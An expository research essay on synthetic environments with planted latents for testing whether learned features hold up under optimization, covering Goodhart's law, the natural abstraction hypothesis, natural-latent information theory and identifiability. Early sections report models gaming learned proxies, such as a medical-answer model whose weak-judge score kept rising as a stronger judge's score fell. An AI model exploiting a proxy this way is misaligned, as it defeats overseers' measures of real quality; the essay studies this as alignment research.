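# Synthetic environments with known hidden variables for testing optimization against learned concepts

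## The question and the terms it needs

A synthetic environment with known hidden variables is an artificial world, usually a computer program, whose designer wrote the rule that generates its data and so knows every quantity behind the data. Researchers can use such environments to study a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. The problem is that an AI system that maximizes something it has learned to represent is maximizing its own internal estimate of that thing, and the estimate can rise even when the thing itself does not.

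In a simulated greenhouse, a program draws a temperature for each day, and twenty thermometers measure it, each with its own noise. A lamp on the heater glows more brightly on warmer days, and a few light meters measure the glow. A neural network receives the thermometer and light meter readings, but not the temperature itself, and learns to predict some of the readings from the others. After training, one of its internal units rises and falls with the temperature. A search procedure then looks for the day on which that unit reads highest. If it chooses among ten ordinary days, it will probably pick a warm one. If it can also set the lamp directly, it may pick a freezing day with a very bright lamp. The result depends on what the unit responds to, and anyone can check whether the chosen day was warm because the program stored the temperature.

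In this example, the data-generating process is the full procedure by which the program makes its days, including the hidden temperature. A latent variable, or latent, affects the observations but is not one of them. The temperature is a planted latent, meaning that the experimenter built it in and knows its value. The lamp's brightness is a decoy latent, a planted variable that tracks the target during training but can be changed without changing the target. A learned feature is a quantity that a trained model computes internally, such as the output of one unit or a direction in its activations (the numbers its units produce). The proxy score is the value of the learned feature that the search raises, and the true score is the value of the planted latent that the feature was meant to track. Optimization pressure is how strongly the search optimizes the proxy score, measured for example by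 the number of candidates it compares.

### When the two scores part

The general worry, called Goodhart's law, is that a pattern that holds in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces this original wording.

The qualifier "tend to" is needed because an imperfect proxy does not always fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy score that equals the true score plus a constant. Every proxy score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all candidates correctly, so choosing the best of n candidates never gives a worse result as n grows. More search does harm only if the error is larger for the candidates the search favours. Depending on how the error behaves, the true score may rise steadily, rise and then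 fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Experiments with language models have produced at least two of these outcomes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on Google's Gemma-3-12B. The probes estimated whether a claim in the model's text was false and whether an attempted correction had fixed it. The researchers used the estimates for corrections as the reward in further training and to pick the best of several attempts. The full system made 58 percent fewer false claims, but 35 of those 58 points came from inserting corrections into the text while the model was still writing it, which has little to do with optimizing a feature. The more telling result is that the share of successful corrections kept rising as the probes chose among more attempts, up to 256. The researchers allow that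 further optimization might change this.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the other outcome in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, to score well with a weaker AI judge that graded medical answers against checklists. Every 20 training steps, they also used a stronger AI judge to grade the model on separate questions, and they kept those scores out of the training. Both judges' scores rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and began to fall, while the weaker judge's kept rising to 72 percent. If the stronger judge is right, the model was worse at step 600 than at step 240.

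So the scores diverge only in some cases, at least within the range of optimization pressure that anyone applied. It would be useful to know in advance which features will hold up under optimization.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One proposed answer starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world has good summaries and that very different minds will find the same ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learning systems arrive at approximately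 the same summaries.

A box of bouncing balls illustrates the reasoning behind the first part. Chaos soon scrambles all information about each ball's position and speed, but information about the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box survives. Those are the quantities in the ideal gas law. Different learners are then supposed to converge on these quantities, whatever their internal design, because no realistic learner can track every ball's position and one that has to predict things at a distance does well to keep only what survives.

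Wentworth proposed one kind of experiment for each part:

- For abstractability, run a detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and see whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional.
- For human-compatibility, run the same sort of simulation and see whether the summaries are ones that people recognize.
- For convergence, train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the trained model.

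He acknowledged that calculating the summaries by brute force means evaluating intractable integrals, and that researchers would also need an efficient way to check whether a trained system has learned a given abstraction. He hoped that theorems would eventually provide most of the support for convergence, but did not yet know what those theorems should be.

The third experiment is half of the test needed for the greenhouse. It ends once the experimenter has found the abstraction in the model, without a further step that maximizes what the model learned.

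Researchers disagree about how much convergence there is. Wentworth and David Lorell are among the more confident. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) cites the success of grafting and merging separately trained networks as part of "ample empirical evidence". The paper itself contributes mathematical conditions under which two agents with the same predictions can translate between their concepts. These conditions define a natural latent, which is roughly a variable that can be inferred from each of several parts of the observations and that accounts for everything those parts have in common. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's programme, found the evidence on neural networks more mixed. Networks often develop similar internal circuits, but repeated training runs of the language model BERT generalize differently, and small networks learning the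 same mathematical task can end up with different representations even when the architecture and the order of the data are identical. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) seems about right in saying that some kind of convergence can sometimes be found and that its extent is unclear.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also point out that the hypothesis assumes the concepts learners actually use are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. One system might track a gear's speed of rotation while another tracks a weighted mixture of its speed and temperature, and varying the weights gives a continuous family of possible concepts. Without gaps, two systems could hold concepts that agree on nearly every ordinary gear, and a strong search would lead straight to the gears on which they disagree.

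### Alignment by default

The hypothesis drew attention in alignment because, if it were true, AI systems might come to pursue human values without much special effort. Wentworth (2020) had argued for this possibility in *Alignment By Default*, a year before the project post.

A system can predict well without having a simple representation of a concept such as "tree". A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it is labelled "tree", and someone who wanted to point at the trees would still have to work out which molecules to group together. Yet in many neural networks trained only to predict, a single unit or direction responds to trees. Wentworth took this as a sign that "tree" is a natural abstraction, and suggested that human values might be represented in a similarly simple way. He gave about a 70 percent chance that a broad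 class of systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

Any training data that people collect about what they want is a flawed stand-in for what they want. But if the system being trained can draw on a predictive model that already represents human values, using that representation may be the easiest way to score well on the flawed data. The system would then use its own model of human values as a proxy for the data, and that model would be a better target than the data themselves. This requires data good enough to pick out human values, yet too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the data collection. Wentworth conceded that there may be no data that meet both conditions. He put the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent given the simple representation, about 10 percent for the whole path in the short term, and perhaps half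 that in the long run. The failure he most expected was a system optimized to look as if it were working.

These are one person's estimates from 2020, and he later complained in the comments that nearly everyone had missed a qualification. He was fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values (trees, cars, other people) are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are.

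Two years later Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, turned the idea into a procedure. People would find the AI's internal concept for whatever target they choose, find the internal process by which the AI searches for plans, and aim that search at the concept. He doubted that this was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal. As in the greenhouse example, a learned feature may be good for recognizing warm days and still be a poor thing to maximize.

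### The hypothesis under test and its rivals

Suppose many networks train independently on the same greenhouse. Some learned features, called shared features, will appear in all of them, up to a stated transformation such as a change of scale. Others, called model-specific features, will have no counterpart in the other networks compared. The hypothesis is that if a shared feature and a model-specific feature track the temperature equally well on ordinary days, and each is optimized equally hard, the true score will be higher for the shared feature. The reasoning is that each training run has its own accidents, such as its random starting weights, and other runs are unlikely to repeat the errors those accidents cause. Features common to all the runs are more likely to come from the greenhouse itself.

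Both features must track the temperature equally well. Otherwise, shared features might simply be more accurate on ordinary data, and checking accuracy would be enough without comparing models.

A competing view is that whether systems share a concept makes no difference once accuracy is equal. *the pointer resolution problem* (2024) gives a reason to take this view seriously. Systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training demanded, so a concept can be common to many systems and still be too fuzzy to serve as a target.

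The more worrying rival hypothesis is that the models share the same exploitable shortcuts. Every network in the greenhouse was trained on data in which the lamp brightened on warm days, so every network may have learned a concept of temperature that includes the lamp. This would be a shared error, common to all the models, whereas the original hypothesis depends on model-specific error, peculiar to one. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay that offers a less ambitious alternative to Wentworth's view, uses image classifiers to argue for the rival. They label ordinary photographs of apples as people do, yet a faint pattern of noise is enough to make one label an apple a toaster. On this account, similar learners under similar pressures reach similar concepts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the concepts belong to the world. If so, looking for shared features could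 do harm, because the agreement would reassure people about exactly the features that a search can exploit.

Each of the three could be true in some worlds and false in others. For example, a greenhouse without a lamp favours the hypothesis, while one whose lamp never fails during training favours the last rival. It is therefore useful to find out how the answer changes with the data-generating process.

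### Why real data cannot settle the matter

For the concepts people care about most, nobody has the true score. The best-known measurements of a true score that rises, peaks and falls come from Gao and colleagues in 2022, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that they used a second learned model as a synthetic substitute for the true score. Yang, Guo and colleagues say their stronger judge "is not ground truth". They argue, correctly, that a fixed bias in either judge could not make one curve fall while the other rises, but they concede that errors that shift as the model changes could. Prasad and colleagues used the same AI grader to label the probes' training data and to grade the final results. They audited its labels by hand, but a mistake the probes had learned from the grader could still have been counted as a success.

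Human values are a harder case because there may be no fixed quantity to measure. *Goodhart: Endgame* points out that humans are physical systems, so anyone who infers their preferences must first choose how to model them, and different choices give different answers.

Some real quantities do have a value that can be checked, but the check tends to fail where it matters. In *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), optimizers and AI agents designed aircraft wings using a learned predictor that estimates a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second. Checking a design requires a fluid simulation that takes about 30 processor-core hours on average. Of 6,629 simulation requests, 4,009 returned no score, and the predictor often predicted strong results in regions where the simulation was unreliable. Searching for the highest prediction leads to such regions, because a wing can rank first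 either by being good or by being badly overrated.

In a synthetic environment, the hidden variable has a known value for any candidate to which the generating recipe still applies, however odd. The experimenter also decides which shortcuts exist, which nobody can do with photographs or medical answers. Without that control, it is hard to tell a sound shared feature from a shared mistake. However, the results apply only to synthetic environments until someone shows that the real world resembles them in the respects that matter.

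The test is a proposed design, and no published study appears to have run all of it. The experimenter writes a data-generating process with planted latents, some of them decoys, and independently trains many models on its output. The experimenter then measures which planted latents each model has recovered and compares the models to separate shared features from model-specific ones. For each feature, a search raises the proxy score under increasing optimization pressure, and the experimenter records the true score at every level. The experimenter then compares the results for shared and model-specific features that were equally accurate at the start.

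## Building a world with redundant hidden variables

The experimenter first writes a data-generating process with a hidden variable that very different learners would benefit from representing. The theory of natural latents is the best-developed account of such variables. It also suits synthetic environments, because the designer can use the program to calculate how close a planted latent comes to being natural before training any networks.

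### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell start from observations that someone has already split into parts, X₁ to Xₙ. Suppose the twenty thermometers in the greenhouse stand in its four corners, five to a corner, and let each corner's readings be one part, or block. A latent Λ is a mediator if the blocks are independent of one another given Λ:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ]

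The temperature is a mediator as long as the thermometers err independently. In that case, someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the north corner's readings from the south corner's.

A latent is redundant if each block alone is enough to work it out, so that some functions f₁ to fₙ satisfy

Λ = f₁(X₁) = … = fₙ(Xₙ)

Noisy instruments never quite allow this, so each condition also has an approximate form with an error ε, in bits. For mediation the error is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the true distribution with the one that would hold if the blocks were independent given Λ:

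D_KL( P[X, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] × P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ] ) ≤ ε

For redundancy the error is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after someone has seen one block:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

An unseen toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. With two blocks, a complete copy of one block meets the mediation condition, even though it includes the errors specific to each of its five thermometers. A constant meets the redundancy condition perfectly but carries no information. A natural latent has to meet both conditions, which leaves very little freedom in choosing it.

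### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. With two blocks of variables, X₁ and X₂, a redundant latent Λ′ can be computed from either block, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a mediator Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Λ′ has just one value for each value of Λ.

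The approximate version takes a few more lines. Write I(A; B | C) for conditional mutual information, the number of bits that B adds about A for someone who already knows C. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁)

≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

= I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₂) + H(Λ′ | X₁)

The last line is the mediation error of Λ between the two blocks plus the redundancy error of Λ′ for each block. If those errors are small, Λ very nearly determines Λ′.

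Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches. Whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

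The result gives a condition under which one agent's latent can be translated into another's. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about the observations but explain them with different latents, each of which is a mediator. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he chose. Redundancy is necessary for this guarantee because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's can be a function of each only if it is redundant. If both agents use natural latents over the same blocks, each latent is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

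In the proposed test, Alice and Bob are two networks trained on the same greenhouse. The theorem gives some reason to expect a translation between their internal variables, but only if the networks make the same predictions, use latents that mediate, and split the observations the same way. It does not guarantee that training produces such latents, or that a latent would occupy a single unit or direction.

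The assumption about predictions is also fragile. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives the example of a channel with a million bits of input and a million bits of output. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, tiny compared with the million-bit message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty. The essay gives a weaker guarantee for latents built in one particular way, with a bound that gets worse as the number of blocks grows. The example is a reason for a designer to compare the networks' predictions on rare kinds of day as well as on average.

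### A hidden bit in four corners

The arithmetic is simplest if each day is either warm or cold. The program tosses a fair coin to set a hidden bit T, and each of the twenty thermometers reports T with a 10 percent chance of error, independently of the others.

T is an exact mediator, because it is the only thing the thermometers have in common. To find its redundancy error, take a single corner. A majority vote among five thermometers goes wrong if three, four or five of them err:

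10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856

That is about 0.86 percent of days. The uncertainty on a given day depends on the majority's margin over the minority. Each thermometer in that margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1.

| Vote in one corner | Share of days | Chance that the majority is wrong | Entropy left (bits) | Share × entropy |
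|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 59.05% | 1 in 59,050 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |
| 4 to 1 | 32.85% | 1 in 730 | 0.0150 | 0.0049 |
| 3 to 2 | 8.10% | 1 in 10 | 0.4690 | 0.0380 |

The last column adds up to H(T | one corner) = 0.043 bits, nearly all of it from the close votes. T is therefore an approximate natural latent, with a mediation error of 0 and a redundancy error of 0.043 bits, and any other exact mediator determines it to within 0.086 bits. A vote among all twenty thermometers is far more reliable and is wrong on about four days in a million.

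The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on grouping the thermometers into blocks. If every thermometer were its own block, T would still be an exact mediator, but a single reading would leave 0.469 bits of uncertainty about T. The theorem would then determine T only to within 0.94 bits, which is almost no guarantee for a variable with 1 bit of entropy. The uncertainty left by one block falls to 0.138 bits with three thermometers per block and 0.005 bits with nine. Wentworth and Lorell recommend large blocks for the related reason that their proven error bound gets worse as the number of blocks increases.

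### Adding a decoy

We now add five light meters to each corner, next to the thermometers. They report a second hidden bit D, whether the heater's lamp is bright or dim, with the same 10 percent error rate. D agrees with T on 95 percent of days. So 47.5 percent of days are warm and bright, 47.5 percent are cold and dim, 2.5 percent are warm and dim, and 2.5 percent are cold and bright.

T is still redundant, since the thermometers are as good as before, but it is no longer a mediator. Someone who knows that the day is warm is still unsure about the lamp, with an entropy of

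−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits

All four corners carry information about the lamp. If the north corner's meters read "dim" on a warm day, the south corner's probably will too. One corner supplies 0.269 of the 0.286 bits, and the four together supply nearly all of them, so the mediation error of T is 4 × 0.269 − 0.286 = 0.79 bits. For just two corners, the error is 0.25 bits. The corners are exactly independent again given both T and D, and a single corner leaves at most 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the pair, so the pair is the natural latent of this greenhouse.

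One objection to relying on natural concepts for alignment is that even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is bad" may be just as natural. The greenhouse example makes this objection precise. There, "seems good but is bad" corresponds to a cold day with a bright lamp. Any single corner is enough to recognize such a day with high confidence, so the concept is redundant, and any mediator determines it.

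The definition also fixes a natural latent only up to relabelling. One network might represent T and D separately, another might represent D together with whether the lamp and the temperature disagree, and a third might number the four kinds of day. These representations all carry the same information. The two conditions don't identify T as the part the designer cares about, so someone who finds the natural latent inside a trained network still has to find T within it.

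Raising the agreement between T and D does not solve the problem. If they agree on 99.9 percent of days, the lamp's entropy given the temperature is only 0.011 bits. T alone is then a good approximate natural latent, and by symmetry so is D. The theorem guarantees that the two are nearly the same variable, but its error terms are averages over the days that the program ordinarily produces, and a search that can set the lamp can exploit a single day on which T and D disagree.

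What does help is moving the light meters. The table shows what happens if only some of the corners have them.

| Corners with light meters | Mediation error of T (bits) | Uncertainty about D in the worst corner (bits) | Approximate natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | T |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | none with small errors |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.31 | none with small errors |
| 4 | 0.79 | at most 0.04 | the pair (T, D) |

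When only one corner has meters, only that corner reveals the lamp's state, and T is natural by itself. When two or three corners have meters, no latent is close to natural. A good mediator has to include the lamp's state, because at least two corners reveal it, but that state can't be recovered from a corner without meters. By the theorem, the mediation and redundancy errors of any latent in these greenhouses add up to at least 0.22 bits.

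This gives the designer a series of worlds in which the target and its thermometers stay the same while the decoy goes gradually from local to fully redundant. Training networks across the series would test whether the natural-latent conditions predict which features the networks share. If the networks all learn the lamp equally well wherever its meters are placed, the conditions have little predictive value.

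### What noise does to a natural latent

All the latents above are only approximately natural, which is unavoidable in a noisy world. *two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the two conditions to results in information theory. In 1973, Gács and Körner asked how much two observers can each compute from their own data while being certain to agree. In 1975, Wyner asked how much information a variable must carry to explain a correlation completely. An exact natural latent exists only when both answers equal the mutual information, the number of bits that one observation gives about the other.

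A little noise breaks that equality. If a fresh coin toss replaces the copy of a fair bit 1 percent of the time, the mutual information between the bit and its copy falls only from 1 bit to 0.955. The amount that two observers can extract with certainty drops from 1 bit to 0, because every combination of values is now possible. If noise flips the copy 10 percent of the time, the mutual information is 0.531 bits, and fully explaining the correlation takes 0.873. In the greenhouse, all five thermometers in a corner err together on one day in 100,000, which rules out an exact natural latent.

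With a hidden bit, the designer can make the remaining error as small as desired by adding thermometers. This is harder with a continuous temperature. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), the sequel to *Two classical answers*, analyzes two observations that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. It measures redundancy error as the information the second observation adds about the latent once the first is known. If the latent is an exact mediator, this error is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for one or both of the observations. The bound approaches half a bit as the observations become nearly identical, and drops to zero only when they coincide.

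The sequel uses a die of unknown bias to explain why, surprisingly, better instruments make the error larger. Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information no matter how precise the estimate already was. A latent that leaves some of the correlation unexplained can do better, but the larger of its two errors still approaches about a fifth of a bit as the observations converge.

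Designers therefore have a reason to begin with discrete latents, where "natural" can mean an error of a few hundredths of a bit. Continuous latents can still be useful. For example, a precisely measured temperature may carry ten bits that both observers can use, and half a bit of disagreement is small by comparison.

The sequel's measure of redundancy allows a latent some randomness that no observation reveals, while H(Λ | Xᵢ) counts that randomness as error. When Wentworth and Lorell posted *Natural Latents* online, they announced a proof that if an approximate natural latent exists under the looser measure, one also exists under the stricter measure. They later added that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem was open. The sequel solves it only for normal distributions. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating H(Λ | Xᵢ) directly for the planted latents.

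### The settings a designer controls

The greenhouse can vary in several ways, and most of them change which latents are natural:

- The number of copies. More thermometers per corner reduce the redundancy error. More corners also mean that a search has more readings to tamper with if it is to fool someone who looks at all of them.
- The noise. If each thermometer errs 30 percent of the time instead of 10, five of them leave 0.55 bits of uncertainty instead of 0.043, and their majority vote is wrong on 16 percent of days.
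- The relative strength of the signals. Suppose the thermometers err 30 percent of the time and the light meters still err 10 percent. The majority of a corner's light meters then matches the temperature on 94 percent of days, against 84 percent for its thermometers. A learner would have good reason to rely on the decoy.
- The correlation between latents. At 50 percent agreement the lamp is an unrelated second variable. At 100 percent, ordinary days contain nothing that could distinguish it from the temperature.
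- Nuisance variables, which affect the observations but are of no interest. A draught in one corner makes that corner less reliable without linking it to the others. A fault in the power supply that leaves a recognizable trace in every corner is redundant, so it becomes part of the natural latent whether or not anyone wants it there.

The designer also has to decide what happens when someone changes a latent or a reading from outside, because the statistics of ordinary days don't determine this. One program might draw the temperature first and set the lamp according to it. Another might draw the lamp's brightness first and let the lamp warm the air. In a third, the heater might control both. With suitable probabilities, all three programs produce exactly the same mixture of days, but they differ when someone brightens the lamp by hand on a cold day. In the second program the air warms up,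 so the lamp is a legitimate way to raise the temperature rather than a decoy. In the other two the air stays cold. The designer also needs a rule for overwriting a thermometer's reading, and the simplest is to leave the temperature and all the other instruments unchanged.

*Constrained latent state modeling* (Quellec, 2026) describes an environment with many of these features. A simulated point mass moves on a bounded plane and bounces off the edges. Its hidden state is its two-dimensional position and velocity. At each of 50 time steps, the learner receives twelve noisy channels. Two measure the position after it has been stretched and shifted by amounts that differ between trajectories, two measure the velocity, and four are nonlinear functions of the position. Three more contain only the biases of imaginary sensors, and the last is a constant. The stretches, shifts and biases are nuisance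 variables. Quellec designed the channels to be redundant, so that without measurement noise the velocity and nonlinear channels would determine the state almost everywhere.

The training set has 5,000 trajectories. Another 1,000 keep the same physics but move the nuisance variables outside their training range, so tests can distinguish a failure to track the mass from a failure caused by unfamiliar sensors. Quellec also generated observations of one trajectory under two nuisance conditions and checked whether a network represented them alike.

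The results suggest that the choice of which readings the learner has to predict is another setting that matters. When Quellec trained networks only to predict all twelve channels, a classifier could identify from their internal states which of four nuisance conditions was in force, with 98.8 percent accuracy. Other networks received the same twelve channels but had to reproduce and predict only the six that were free of nuisance variables. For those networks, the classifier's accuracy was 25.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Learners can therefore form quite different representations from the same observations.

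Quellec's environment has no decoy, so it would need one before anybody could use it for the proposed test. It would also need blocks.

### Who chooses the blocks

The choice of blocks for Quellec's readings affects which latents are natural, and the right choice is not obvious. The sensor biases are nuisance variables that stay fixed throughout a trajectory. If each trajectory is split into an early and a late half, either half is enough to estimate the biases. They are then redundant, so every mediator has to carry them, which makes them natural. Splitting the readings by channel instead favours the position, because information about it is spread across several channels while each bias appears in only one.

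The greenhouse has the same problem. If its instruments are grouped into thermometers and light meters instead of by corner, the pair (T, D) is no longer the natural latent, even though the greenhouse itself is unchanged. T alone now exactly mediates between the two blocks, and so does D alone. But the light meters leave about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about T, and the thermometers leave about 0.29 bits about D, so neither variable is close to redundant.

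*Natural Latents* assumes that the agents agree on a division, without deriving one. *Abstractions are not Natural* objects more broadly, arguing that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Systems that operate in different environments or have different memory limits will also form different concepts.

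To isolate the role of goals, the essay describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares. One player scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. A short program for playing this game will probably group the squares into halves, while a program of unlimited length can list a separate rule for each square. Another player, who needs a white rim and a black centre, has no use for halves. The prediction is plausible but untested, since nobody trained these players. If the hypothesis covers only systems with similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals, it is close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

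Wentworth replied in the comments that the systems do need mostly the same environment, but not the same sensors. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He also denied that the systems need similar goals or constraints, and said that a failure to converge across different ones would count heavily against the hypothesis. He did require that the goals reward general-purpose ability and that the systems acquire it. Weaker systems would use only some of the natural concepts, and might differ in which ones they use.

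Another reply is that space and time already provide a rough division into blocks, because any physical observer has sensors in particular places and receives readings at particular times. On this view, the corners of the greenhouse are a better choice than "all the thermometers", because an observer could stand in each corner. Dividing by space and time is a reasonable default, but it does not settle how large the blocks should be, or whether to cut by place or by time.

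Wentworth's reply protects the hypothesis but makes the experiment less conclusive. He expects only partial overlap between weak systems, and the networks in a toy greenhouse are weak because they are small and do one narrow task. A defender could therefore blame a failure to converge on the networks' limited capability, while a critic could attribute convergence to the designer giving them the same instruments, task and architecture.

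A designer can weaken both excuses by varying the learners as well as the world. Some networks could receive only the north and east corners, and others only the south and west. Some could predict one corner from the rest, and others tomorrow's readings from today's. *Abstractions are not Natural* mentions a similar suggestion, to measure how different two systems' goals must be before their concepts differ by much. The result would be a curve relating differences in goals to differences in concepts, rather than a yes-or-no answer about whether abstractions are natural.

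The designer should also write down the blocks before training anything and calculate the errors of T, D and the pair under several divisions. If T is natural under one division but not another, anyone who claims that networks share T "because it is natural" has to say which division they mean and give evidence that the networks' own inputs and tasks divide the readings that way.

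## Which hidden variables a learner can recover in principle

A designer can calculate how natural each planted latent is without training anything, but this doesn't establish whether a network that sees only the readings can work out which hidden variables produced them. Whether it can in principle depends on whether the statistical model is identifiable. A model is identifiable if different values of its unknowns always produce different distributions of data, so unlimited data would leave only one answer.

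*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the idea with two coins. The first lands heads with an unknown probability, which can be estimated from a long enough run of tosses. The second is a simulation that draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is positive. Only the ratio of the distribution's mean to its standard deviation can be estimated from its tosses. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. A better estimation method would not help, because the problem lies in the model.

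For a trained network, structural identifiability means that training yields a representation that matches the true latents, up to a simple transformation. Statistical identifiability is weaker. It means only that repeated training yields the same representation, which could still fail to match the true latents.

Most of the theorems concern continuous latents, so we now treat the temperature T and the humidity H as real numbers instead of bits, each measured as a deviation from its average.

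### What "up to a transformation" allows

Readings can't determine the units or order in which a network should store its latents. Theorems therefore guarantee recovery only up to some class of transformations, and these classes vary widely in what they allow.

| Class | What may happen to the latents | Example of two learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | They change order, and a constant multiplies each one | 3H and −2T |
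| Elementwise nonlinear | They change order, and each passes through its own invertible function | H³ and eᵀ |
| Affine | Each feature is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant, and the map as a whole is invertible | T + H + 1 and T − H |
| Blockwise | Latents in one block mix in any invertible way, but never with those in another block | T + H³ and H, where T and H form a block |

The class matters here because the proposed test maximizes a learned feature. Ranking days by eᵀ gives the same order as ranking them by temperature, so the search finds the warmest day. Maximizing −2T finds the coldest day, but one pair of labelled days is enough to reveal the reversed sign. With T + H + 1, the search may choose a muggy day over a hotter dry one, and with T + H³ it may choose a cold day of extreme humidity. For anyone who intends to maximize a single feature, there is therefore a large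 difference between recovering each latent and blockwise recovery, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, call weaker but often more realistic.

Some theorems leave even more ambiguity than the elementwise class. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the simplest versions of one family of results recover only the square of each latent. For temperature T, the square is high on both freezing and hot days.

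### Why readings alone are not enough

Suppose that T and H are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

p(t, h) = (1/2π) exp(−(t² + h²)/2)

which depends only on how far the point (t, h) lies from the origin. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

U = (T + H)/√2 and V = (T − H)/√2

Like T and H, U and V are independent standard normal variables. If a function of T and H produces the readings, some function of U and V produces the same readings with the same probabilities. So no amount of data could show that a network representing U and V has made a mistake. But U is average on a day that is one unit warmer and one unit drier than usual, and maximizing U favours days that are both warm and humid.

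If the mixing is linear, this problem does not arise for latents with other distributions. When T and H are uniform, for example, their joint distribution fills a square, and the rotated variables are no longer independent, because V must be zero when U is at its maximum. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this fact by searching for the combinations of readings that are least like a normal distribution, since a sum of independent variables is usually closer to normal than the variables themselves.

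If the mixing can be any nonlinear function, the problem comes back. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) explains that applying a function to each latent separately can give it any distribution, including a normal one. A rival explanation can therefore be built by stretching each latent until it is normal, rotating the pair, and then undoing the stretching. Let temperature T and humidity H be uniform between 0 and 1, so that 0.9 means warmer or more humid than 90 percent of days. With a 45-degree rotation, the first new variable is 0.965 on a day that scores 0.9 on both. It is 0.5 on both a hot, dry day (0.9 and 0.1) and a cold, humid one (0.1 and 0.9). The new variables are independent and uniform, like T and H.

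An older construction, which the statistician Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s, shows that independence alone is not enough to identify the hidden variables. Given any two quantities computed from the readings, x₁ and x₂, one can replace x₂ with its percentile among days with the same x₁. That percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁. Nearly any quantity can serve as x₁, so nearly any quantity can pass for one of the independent hidden variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized the result slightly in 1999. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) adds that just taking the same quantities in a different order gives a different solution.

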